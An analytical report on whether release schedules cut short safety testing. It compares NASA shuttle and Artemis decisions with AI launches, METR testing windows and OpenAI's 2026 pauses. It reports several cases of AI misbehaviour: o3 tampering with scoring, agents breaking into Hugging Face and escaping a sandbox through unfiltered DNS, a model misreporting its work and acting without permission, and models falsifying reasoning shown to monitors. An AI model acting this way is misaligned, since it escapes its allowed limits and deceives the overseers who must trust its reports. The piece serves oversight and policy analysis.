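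The new system was tested in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned another set of foam ramps. Griffin overruled them, partly because waiting would leave less time for the remaining station flights before the shuttle's retirement in 2010. Neither official appealed, because the crew could shelter on the station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely. The schedule still influenced the decision, but Griffin had heard the objections before he made it. In 1986, managers at Marshall had not passed on the objections to launching Challenger.

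NASA also created an independent team of troubleshooters, the NASA Engineering and Safety Center. Ralph Roe, a shuttle manager who later led it, told Federal News Network that the October 2002 strike should have been "the perfect close call", and that outside experts could have taken a fresh look at it.

NASA still has three branches of technical authority, for engineering, safety and health. In 2017 the agency began a review of whether the arrangement still met the board's intent, according to minutes from NASA (2018). The review covered how the authorities were funded, which the board had considered essential to their independence.

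### The heat shield of Artemis II

NASA faced a similar choice before Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. On an uncrewed test flight in 2022, the Orion capsule's heat shield had lost chunks of charred material in 103 places. NASA investigated for two years and postponed the crewed flight more than once, partly because of other faults. In December 2024 it announced that gas trapped inside the shield had cracked it during re-entry. The Artemis II shield was already attached to its capsule, and NASA decided to keep it and change the re-entry path, which was quicker than fitting a new shield. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who flew on the 2005 shuttle mission, argued publicly that NASA did not understand the problem well enough to risk a crew.

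The capsule splashed down safely on 10 April. In October, NASA (2026) reported that the shield had performed as expected. It had lost material in only nine places, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Says Artemis II Shield Had Tenfold Lower Char Loss* (2026), and tests were continuing.

One safe return proves little, since shuttles had landed safely after foam strikes for two decades. The drop from 103 places to nine is better evidence, because NASA's explanation had predicted less damage on the new path. NASA also handled the date better than in 2002, when it flew two shuttles before its engineers were due to explain the missing foam. It did not fly Orion again until it had an explanation for the missing char. The schedule may still have influenced the decision to keep the old shield. To judge that, outsiders would need to know what NASA's engineers would have chosen if a replacement had been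 ready.

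## GPT-4o and AI launches timed to product events

Like NASA, OpenAI both sets its launch dates and decides whether a launch is safe. On 13 May 2024, it held a livestream to present GPT-4o, a model that could talk, listen and interpret images. The next day, Google opened its annual developer conference, where it shows its new AI products.

The fullest account of the launch is a July 2024 Washington Post report, carried by the Sun Journal. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and that some of the safety team felt pressured to rush their tests to meet it. The tests covered catastrophic risks, such as the model helping someone build biological weapons. OpenAI had adopted its formal procedure for these tests, the Preparedness Framework, only months earlier, and GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply it. The testers completed the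 work in a single week, despite complaints from employees.

Before the tests began, OpenAI invited staff to a party to celebrate the model. One of the three people complained to the Post that OpenAI had planned the celebration before anyone knew whether the model was safe. The invitation suggests that nobody in charge expected the tests to change the launch date, though it doesn't prove that the decision was already final, since OpenAI could have canceled the party.

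Two former employees made similar complaints in public. Jan Leike, who had helped lead a team working on long-term AI risks, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders spoke of safety work rushed to meet shipping dates, but he had left in February, so he was describing earlier projects.

### Whether a week was enough

OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team, giving the company's side anonymously, told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and this was "just not the best way to do it".

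He describes a good deal of preparation. In April he told company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that time would be tight. They agreed that if the new version of GPT-4o produced alarming results, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests for several weeks and booked human evaluators in different cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

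With enough people ready to start, a team can do as many hours of testing in a week as in an ordinary month. But interpreting the results is harder to speed up, and the preparedness team had warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that the group would have limited time to do so.

The fallback plan was sensible because it let OpenAI respond to a bad result by launching a different model instead of cancelling the event. It would have worked only if the testers and advisers recognised a bad result within days. They found nothing that stopped the launch, and even many of the dismayed employees had expected the model to pass. The date probably reduced the time for analysis, but there is no sign that it changed the decision.

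Outsiders had little to check when GPT-4o launched. OpenAI didn't publish the model's system card until August, and METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's own report on the model as dated 7 August, 86 days after the launch.

### The promise of more time

Eight days after launching GPT-4o, in a safety update for a summit in Seoul, OpenAI (2024) promised to "introduce additional time for safety testing before major launches". The promise covered the period before its next frontier model, and the company did not say how much time it would add. A spokesperson later told the Washington Post that OpenAI had committed to allowing more time for the process.

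According to the same update, more than 70 outside experts helped to assess GPT-4o. They also examined earlier versions, and OpenAI used the weaknesses they found to build tests for later ones. The one-week figure covers the formal tests for catastrophic risks, so GPT-4o had more than a week of safety work in total. OpenAI had also promised the White House in 2023 to have new models tested inside and outside the company before release. It could truthfully say it had done so, since that pledge set no minimum time either.

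### What the lawsuits allege about the date

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in California. Their 16-year-old son had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Their complaint alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, brought the GPT-4o launch forward to 13 May after learning that Google would present its new Gemini model on 14 May, and that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. Seven further lawsuits filed that November repeat the claim that OpenAI compressed months of testing into a week to beat Google. OpenAI disputes that it is responsible for Raine's death.

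These are allegations, and their one-week figure may come from the Post, so it does not confirm the newspaper's report. The Post's sources said OpenAI's leaders had set the date, but the article does not mention Google's conference as the reason. The timing is suggestive but weak evidence, because there are so many conferences and rival launches in a year that a release could fall near one by chance. Google had also announced its conference date months in advance, so OpenAI could have planned its tests around it. The best evidence would be internal messages that show an earlier launch plan and the reason for changing it.

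If the allegation is true, the pressure to launch came purely from the calendar. A rival's conference has no bearing on whether a model is safe, and waiting until June would not have harmed any users.

### From months to days

In April 2025, eleven months after the promise of additional time, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had instead cut the time for testing. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) reproduces the article. Eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said it had become less thorough, and that staff and outside groups had recently been given days for work that used to take months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its launch in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a model designed for reasoning through complex problems. The newspaper's sources blamed competition with companies such as Google, Meta and xAI.

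The article also raised two problems with the models that were tested. OpenAI had said it would train customised versions of its models on specialised data, such as virology, to find out how dangerous a determined user could make them, but it had done this only to a limited extent, with an older and less capable model. Testers also often received a checkpoint, a version saved before training ended, which the company kept improving.

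OpenAI said that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient, that there was no agreed method for the customised versions, and that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

The comparison with GPT-4 is partly unfair, because that model was a large and unfamiliar advance and people did much of the testing by hand. Six months of testing would also be hard to repeat at the pace of releases in 2025. A company that releases a model every two months and tests each for six has three models in testing at any time and delays each one by half a year.

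But one tester told the Financial Times that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Suppose, hypothetically, that testers have the same chance of discovering a particular ability each day and take 60 days on average to find it. Their chance of finding it within t days is then 1 − exp(−t/60), which is 95 percent for six months, 22 percent for 15 days and 11 percent for a week. If automation makes the search four times as fast, the chance for 15 days rises to 63 percent. OpenAI's efficiencies could therefore make up for much, but not all, of the lost time, and they help least with dangers that nobody has thought to write an automated test for.

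### How long METR had

METR's work gives the most useful comparison of testing times because the group has evaluated models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. METR focuses on what models can do by themselves, especially in AI research. The o3 figure comes from the model's system card, in which OpenAI says METR's work "spanned 15 days", though the technology site The Decoder says three weeks. METR's reports on 2026 models, including METR (2026), do not all state how long the testers had.

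| Model and date | METR's time | Version tested | What METR said |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | From a week before release (METR) | Earlier checkpoint | – |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | 15 days | Earlier checkpoints | "relatively short time" |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | About two weeks (METR) | An early checkpoint, then the final one | Had to allow for a bug in the final checkpoint |
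| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | "minimal set of tasks" (METR) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Not stated | Final checkpoint, and one without safeguards | No robust measurement (METR) |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | 10 business days | A version with visible reasoning | "preliminary assessment" (METR) |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | 10 business days | Not stated | "preliminary evaluation" (METR) |
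| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Not stated | Early snapshot | Observations date from 23 September (METR) |

The stated times range from one week to about two and did not shrink between early 2025 and late 2026. Ten business days is half of what the EU code suggests for most evaluations. METR is one of the best-known evaluators, so smaller groups may well get less. Charnock and colleagues' figure of about a week for two Claude models in 2025 supports this, as do testers' reports to Axios in 2026 that they had only days.

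METR had fifteen days to test o3, which it described as relatively little time in a remark quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It had tried the model only with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task, and it expected that more effort would produce higher scores, so its results were a low estimate of what o3 could do. METR still caught the model cheating. In one task, which asked it to speed up a piece of code, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts.

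METR's dated log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, shows how quickly two weeks can go:

- On 4 November 2025, METR received an early checkpoint, and the next day it sent OpenAI a list of questions.
- On 7 November a second checkpoint arrived.
- On 10 November OpenAI answered the most critical questions.
- On 11 November OpenAI said that the second checkpoint was the final one.
- On 12 November it warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally run its tests again.
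- On 14 November METR sent OpenAI a draft of its report.

Unless its report says otherwise, METR collected its published results after the warning. It had two days to do so before the draft, and a week before the report came out on 19 November. Two days may be enough for automated tasks, since computers can run many at once, but people need longer to read the model's reasoning. METR examined the reasoning in 81 transcripts, some of them from the early checkpoint, and called its sample "very limited".

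Evaluators also learn less in the same number of days as models improve. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR trusted neither figure. It also could not set an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities with its hardest tasks, and would have had to develop new tasks to do so. Developing them takes months, and evaluators would need to do that work before a model arrives.

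For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. This saves time, but it makes the evaluators more dependent on the company whose product they are assessing. Testing earlier also has a drawback, because the model may change before release. METR made its observations on Mythos 5.2 from an early snapshot, 47 days before the release.

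Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that Anthropic had left the UK's AI Security Institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time. Later that month, in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly reported that the institute would not get to test new models from either company.

### Whether rival launches bunch

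People who follow AI often notice two companies launching models in the same week and conclude that one of them rushed. Some of these coincidences would happen anyway. Suppose a company has three rivals, each of which releases six models a year on weekdays chosen at random. The two days on either side of a launch, together with the launch day, include between three and five weekdays. The average is 3.8, out of 261 in a year. The chance that none of the 18 rival releases falls in that period is

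(1 − 3.8/261)^18 ≈ 0.77.

About 23 percent of the company's releases would come within two days of a rival's by chance alone. If every company avoided Mondays and Fridays, the figure would be 29 percent.

Companies release many versions of each model, so a comparison with real dates needs a rule for which ones to count. The list below covers OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in 2025. It includes each full-size, general-purpose language model with a new name or version number, dated to the first day the public could use it, even as a preview. It leaves out coding models, open-weight models (which anyone can download), models sold mainly as small or fast versions, and variants that differ only in spending longer on each answer.

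| Company | Releases in 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (27 February), GPT-4.1 (14 April), o3 (16 April), GPT-5 (7 August), GPT-5.1 (12 November), GPT-5.2 (11 December) |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro (5 February), Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 March), Gemini 3 Pro (18 November) |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February), Claude 4 (22 May), Claude Opus 4.1 (5 August), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November) |
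| xAI | Grok 3 (17 February), Grok 4 (9 July), Grok 4.1 (17 November) |

Four of the 17 releases (24 percent) came within two days of a rival's. The two pairs were Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 in August, and Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro in November. These companies released fewer models than the example assumes, so chance alone would produce about 17 percent, or roughly three releases. Random dates would give two or more such pairs in about 45 percent of years, so the 2025 dates are no evidence of bunching.

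A rule that included Gemini 2.5 Flash, released on 17 April, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released on 19 November, would also have to include the other small and coding models, many of which came out on days when no rival launched anything. Adding only those two would be selective, and would raise the count to 7 of 19, or 37 percent.

For 2026, the models that METR tested allow only a rough check of whether companies time their launches against each other. Anthropic released four of them, on 9 June, 1 September, 22 September and 9 November, according to METR's reports, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). METR published its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, 17 days from the nearest of these releases. With only one OpenAI date and none from Google or xAI, a match would have been unlikely even if companies do coordinate their timing in this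 way. On 5 February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other, which looks deliberate. The rule for 2025 would exclude that pair because GPT-5.3-Codex is a coding model.

A company that deliberately times a launch to match a rival's hasn't necessarily cut testing short. It can finish its tests and hold the model until the rival moves, so that the rival's launch only delays the release. A company's own event may create more pressure, because the company has to announce the date weeks ahead. Anthropic released Claude 4 at its developer conference in May 2025, two days after Google's conference opened. Whether such a date does harm depends on whether the company had finished testing when it announced the date.

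### Short tests and later harm

Testing GPT-4 for longer seems to have made it safer. Lauren Kahn, who examined its use for cyberattacks on military systems, and other security testers found that its answers became considerably safer over the testing period, according to the Financial Times (2023). OpenAI had time to train the model to refuse malicious requests before the launch. This improvement and the abilities that testers discovered after two months are the best evidence that extra weeks of testing make a difference, although the evidence comes from one model and an older way of testing.

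The connection between GPT-4o's week of tests and the deaths in the lawsuits is much weaker. The tests checked for catastrophic risks such as help with weapons, so a second or third week of them would probably not have shown how the model would respond to a distressed teenager over months of conversation. Raine died 11 months after the launch. OpenAI had changed the model several times by then and could have improved its handling of such conversations at any point.

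A later OpenAI update supports the view that the choice of tests can matter more than how long testing lasts. In April 2025 the company withdrew a new version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. OpenAI acknowledged that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it had released the update because other results were good. None of the tests it used to approve releases specifically measured flattery.

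Giving outside testers longer access before release would not have helped with some of the most serious incidents of 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, they did so during an internal evaluation, much earlier in development than outsiders usually test. OpenAI later paused some of its training over such problems, so at least in that case safety work interrupted the schedule. METR likewise argues that pre-release tests cannot establish whether a model has merely learned to evade the company's monitoring, because that would require deep access to internal systems.

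Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to offer such access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like" access. OpenAI began a more restricted pilot a month later. METR's summary for Mythos 5.2 refers readers to its later assessment of Anthropic for a broader picture, because METR had seen much more internal information by the time of that assessment.

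More testing time helps only if companies act on what the testers find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation groups. For 154 of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk (86 percent), the company had publicly documented no specific and proportionate response that it attributed to the finding. Companies may have fixed some of these problems before launch without saying who found them. But if even half of the 154 findings led to no change, an extra week of testing would often have added to the report without changing the model.

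## AI releases and training runs that were slowed or stopped in 2026

In 2026, safety concerns changed the timetable for several of OpenAI's models. The US government asked for one of the delays, and OpenAI decided on the others itself.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI slowed or stopped | What prompted it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Release of GPT-5.6 | Strong hacking abilities | 13 days of restricted access |
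| 7 August | Development and release of Astra | Results of hacking tests | First release 27 days later |
| Announced 18 August | Some training of models meant for release | A break-in by OpenAI's agents, and the early tests of Astra | Two weeks |
| 20 September | Training and evaluation of its strongest models | An agent's escape from its test environment | 11 days |
| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Results of behaviour tests | Cancelled |

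### GPT-5.6 and the government's customer list

After OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to release it first to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A person familiar with the request told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Mythos is an Anthropic model that was unusually good at cybersecurity work, and Anthropic had released it only to selected partners in April.

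Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about the request on 24 June. The next day he wrote in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information, a technology news site. About 20 companies got access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected officials to approve each customer.

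No law appears to have required any of this. An executive order of 2 June had set up voluntary government testing of new models, with a 30-day window for access before release, according to SmarterX, which produces a podcast on AI. The order also bars any mandatory federal licence or clearance for releasing a model. Officials had until August to decide which models the testing should cover. A list of approved customers therefore went well beyond the order's voluntary review, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* points out.

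OpenAI had good reason to agree to the preview, because earlier that month the Commerce Department had banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect forced Anthropic to take both models off the market. Altman told his staff that agreeing was the best way to release GPT-5.6 widely as soon as possible. OpenAI publicly objected to making such a process the long-term default, saying it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems against attack.

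OpenAI held back the full release of GPT 5.6 pending tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and meetings with officials. It kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve the model. On 7 July a source said that the administration had given its approval, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). A White House official disputed this account, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing was entirely up to the companies. The official described the executive order fairly, but OpenAI had plainly been waiting for approval.

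The 13 days were close to the "couple of weeks" that Altman had hoped for in June. The government had not finished writing standards for such releases, so outsiders can't tell what test result would have delayed GPT-5.6 further. The extra tests may have been a real check, or the two weeks may mainly have given several departments time to agree.

### The August pause

OpenAI's own pauses began in July. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a few staff a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the usual pre-release evaluations had missed, so OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to design new tests.

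The same month, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided separately whether each kind of work could safely resume.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It attributed the halt to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

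OpenAI had announced on 7 August that it could not rule out the model reaching the Critical level of its framework. The framework already required safeguards during the development of any model at that level, whether or not the company planned to release it. Like the FDA's requirement of two months of follow-up for Covid-19 vaccines, this rule was set before anyone had to apply it. However, OpenAI set the rule itself, and the decision to delay was its own. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The August announcement does not name the person or group that ordered the two-week halt.

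During the halt, OpenAI strengthened the barriers around its research systems, had testers attack them, and extended its monitoring to more of its work. Detectors now check a model's internal activity continuously and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff get an urgent alert and are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule requires whoever wants to continue to show that nothing is wrong, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that flying was dangerous on the night before Challenger's launch. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

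OpenAI resumed work in stages after a two-week halt, and it named no single test that it had to pass before the halt could end. On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold. The announcement described the halt in the past tense, so the public apparently learned of it only after it was over.

### Astra's release in September

On 1 September, after more evaluations, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. It launched the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got it first, and that paying ChatGPT users and developers were due to follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

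The extra testing confirmed the danger, and OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards and a staged release, which the framework allows. Because OpenAI had not announced a date, it is hard to say how much this delayed the launch. The company still had commercial reasons to move quickly. It said Astra surpassed Anthropic's best models, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes the company as trying to regain the initiative.

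### The halt from 20 September to 1 October

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training was working on an information-retrieval task inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The sandbox did not properly filter requests to the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and the agent used this gap to reach a public chatbot on the internet. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. The agent escaped despite the repairs in August and a training process that already penalised such escapes.

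OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models, and stopped using them internally with tools. ChatGPT and its other public services continued. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company announced the halt on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

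That condition set no deadline for the engineers, but it also gave outsiders no way to check whether the company had met it. OpenAI blocked the gap at two independent layers and abandoned the affected training run instead of restarting it. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company also barred internet access during frontier training. Training resumed on 1 October.

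The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks later. That week the safety groups METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*, a report by the financial news site 华尔街见闻. The safeguards may therefore have been incomplete when training resumed, although restarting after 11 days could still have been reasonable if the remaining gaps were minor.

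### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

While training was halted, OpenAI also cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October, but announced the cancellation on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) says it was unclear whether a new version of Astra was to feature there.

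Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. According to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up a real improvement by scrapping it.

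The cancellation is the year's clearest case of test results changing the decision itself. OpenAI did not attribute it to an accident or to the training halt. Cancelling was probably easier because the company still had a leading model to offer, GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for less than a month. OpenAI's plan for GPT-4o in 2024 relied on a similar fallback.

Outside experts welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout but disliked how much it depended on the company. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said that such choices "should not solely depend on the company's voluntary process", according to Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed might leave the underlying problem in place, so OpenAI would need evidence that any improvement held up outside those tests.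 Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but acknowledged that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was publicly available by 17 November. The cancellation seems to have delayed OpenAI by about a month, judging by its October target. OpenAI does not seem to have disclosed how long it tested the new version. If any of the model's reinforcement learning took place after the restart on 1 October, the rest of its training and its final tests took less than seven weeks. Astra got additional testing in August, but there is no good evidence that longer tests became the norm. METR, for example, got no more time with new models in September than it had in 2025.

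### What staff told Axios in November

On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said the models were far more powerful than anything on sale and had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning, or wrote a misleading version of it for the people and systems monitoring them.

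The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the best models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. Several employees said their executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and researchers feared the companies would put profit first.

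OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold a model back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security. It also warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face break-in supports this, because unreleased models carried it out.

The sources were anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show how common these views are. Parts of the account are supported on the record. In August Altman said that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). An unreleased Claude model had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the gap in ability between internal and public models is real. The fear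 about executives is a prediction, and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra eight weeks earlier is some evidence against it.

### Did it take an incident?

A release date can change before anything has gone wrong. Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, and the government restricted GPT-5.6 in June, because of what the models could do, not in response to an accident with either model. The cases in this section can be read as proof that a release date will change when the evidence is alarming enough, or that it usually changes only after something has gone wrong.

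But OpenAI halted training twice, each time after an escape or a break-in, and it decided to slow Astra and drop GPT-6.1 Astra within about ten weeks of the Hugging Face incident. In April 2025, it had released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite testers' doubts. The most likely explanation is that the Hugging Face incident made OpenAI's leaders take bad test results more seriously.

The earlier approval threshold of about 9 percent assumed a tenfold difference in harm. Suppose a serious incident convinces the company's leaders that a dangerous release would do twice as much harm as they had thought. The threshold would fall to 1/21, or about 5 percent. A model with a 7 percent chance of being dangerous would pass in June, before the incident, but fail in September on the same test results.

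In February, Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. It argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued. In August, it said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that had made OpenAI pause. Over the summer, however, it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had got out of their test environments. Beijing Business Today (北京商报) reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended non-essential training.

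None of the postponed dates was very firm. OpenAI had not announced a launch day for Astra, and its October target for GPT-6.1 Astra was internal. Postponing a launch is much harder after a company has invited the press and promised customers a product, as OpenAI had done by the time it presented GPT-4o. The events of 2026 show that companies can move internal targets, but provide little evidence about whether they would postpone an announced launch.

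### Officials who bring their own calendar

A government that controls access to new models can resist a company's launch schedule, as one did with GPT-5.6. But officials also face elections, summits and trade disputes, so they could hold back a model until after a vote or clear one early to have good news for a summit.

There is no evidence that this happened with GPT-5.6. The restrictions lasted two weeks and ended four months before the midterm elections, and no obvious political event depended on them. But politics did affect how the review worked. Disputes within the administration over how strict testing should be had delayed the June executive order for weeks, so the order was only three weeks old when GPT-5.6 was ready, and officials had to improvise.

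The White House made a request rather than issuing an order, so there was no published standard, no fixed end date, and apparently no written decision that OpenAI or anyone else could challenge. The White House reviews that held up safety rules in 2012 had a formal limit of 90 days, though officials found ways around it. In early August 2026 the administration briefed companies on its new testing framework, but the companies still didn't know how long a review would take or who would carry it out.

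Approving customers one at a time gives officials another opportunity for favouritism. Two weeks of exclusive use of a leading model may be worth a lot to the 20 companies that get it, and officials could use that access to reward allies without saying anything false about safety.

Political pressure could also push towards early release. After meeting China's president in September, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and intended to stay there, Condon reports. An official who shares that view might approve a model despite doubts about its safety, to protect the lead. A fixed period for government tests, starting when officials receive the model, would make it harder to delay or hurry a release for political reasons, if officials couldn't quietly waive or extend it.

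## Minimum waiting periods before an AI model is used or released

A waiting period is a fixed minimum time between a starting event, such as the end of training, and the use or release of a model. The FDA's review clock, by contrast, sets the longest time a decision is supposed to take. A company with a 60-day waiting period can still choose its launch date, but if training runs late, the launch moves and the testers still get 60 days. Without such a rule, if training runs late and the launch date is fixed, the testers get only the time that remains.

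For US law, OpenAI has proposed nearly the opposite of a minimum wait. Its framework would require the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate a frontier model before release, but the centre could not block the model, and the developer could release it if the centre missed a deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the framework from the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the requirement would then be only as strong as the centre's capacity to keep up. A minimum wait stops the developer from gaining when the evaluator is slow, although it doesn't give the evaluator more staff.

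The EU code suggests 20 business days, or four weeks, for most evaluations. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 apparently had the longest documented window of any recent model, which was also exactly four weeks. METR got access on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results about three weeks later, on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, which left it six days to act on the results. A waiting period that covers only the testing would leave no time to fix the problems it finds.

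### Three proposals from 2026

Three proposals from 2026 would impose a minimum waiting period, though none is mainly about launch dates. Anna Wang, writing in a personal capacity, wants to guarantee time for safety tests (*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, 2026). The other two proposals aim to slow recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out one on 30 November (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026), and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out the other (*How to pace the US frontier*, 2026).

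| | Wang | Amodei | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | 60 to 90 days at first | Perhaps nine months |
| Clock starts | When the developer files the model's fingerprint with an auditor | When training ends | When training ends |
| What it blocks | All internal use except safety testing | Use in making future frontier models more capable | Use in AI research and development |
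| Models covered | Those well above the last model to complete its wait | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities | All models |
| Exceptions | The auditor can free one named version in an emergency | An agency can lengthen the wait; no waiver proposed | Ideally testing, safety research and monitoring |
| Cost of a breach | A penalty, not yet specified | No set penalty; ordinary liability remains | Not specified |

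The fingerprint in Wang's proposal is a hash, a short string of characters computed from a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Changing even one weight produces a different hash, so an auditor who has the hash can later check, without keeping a copy of the model, whether a company is running the version it filed.

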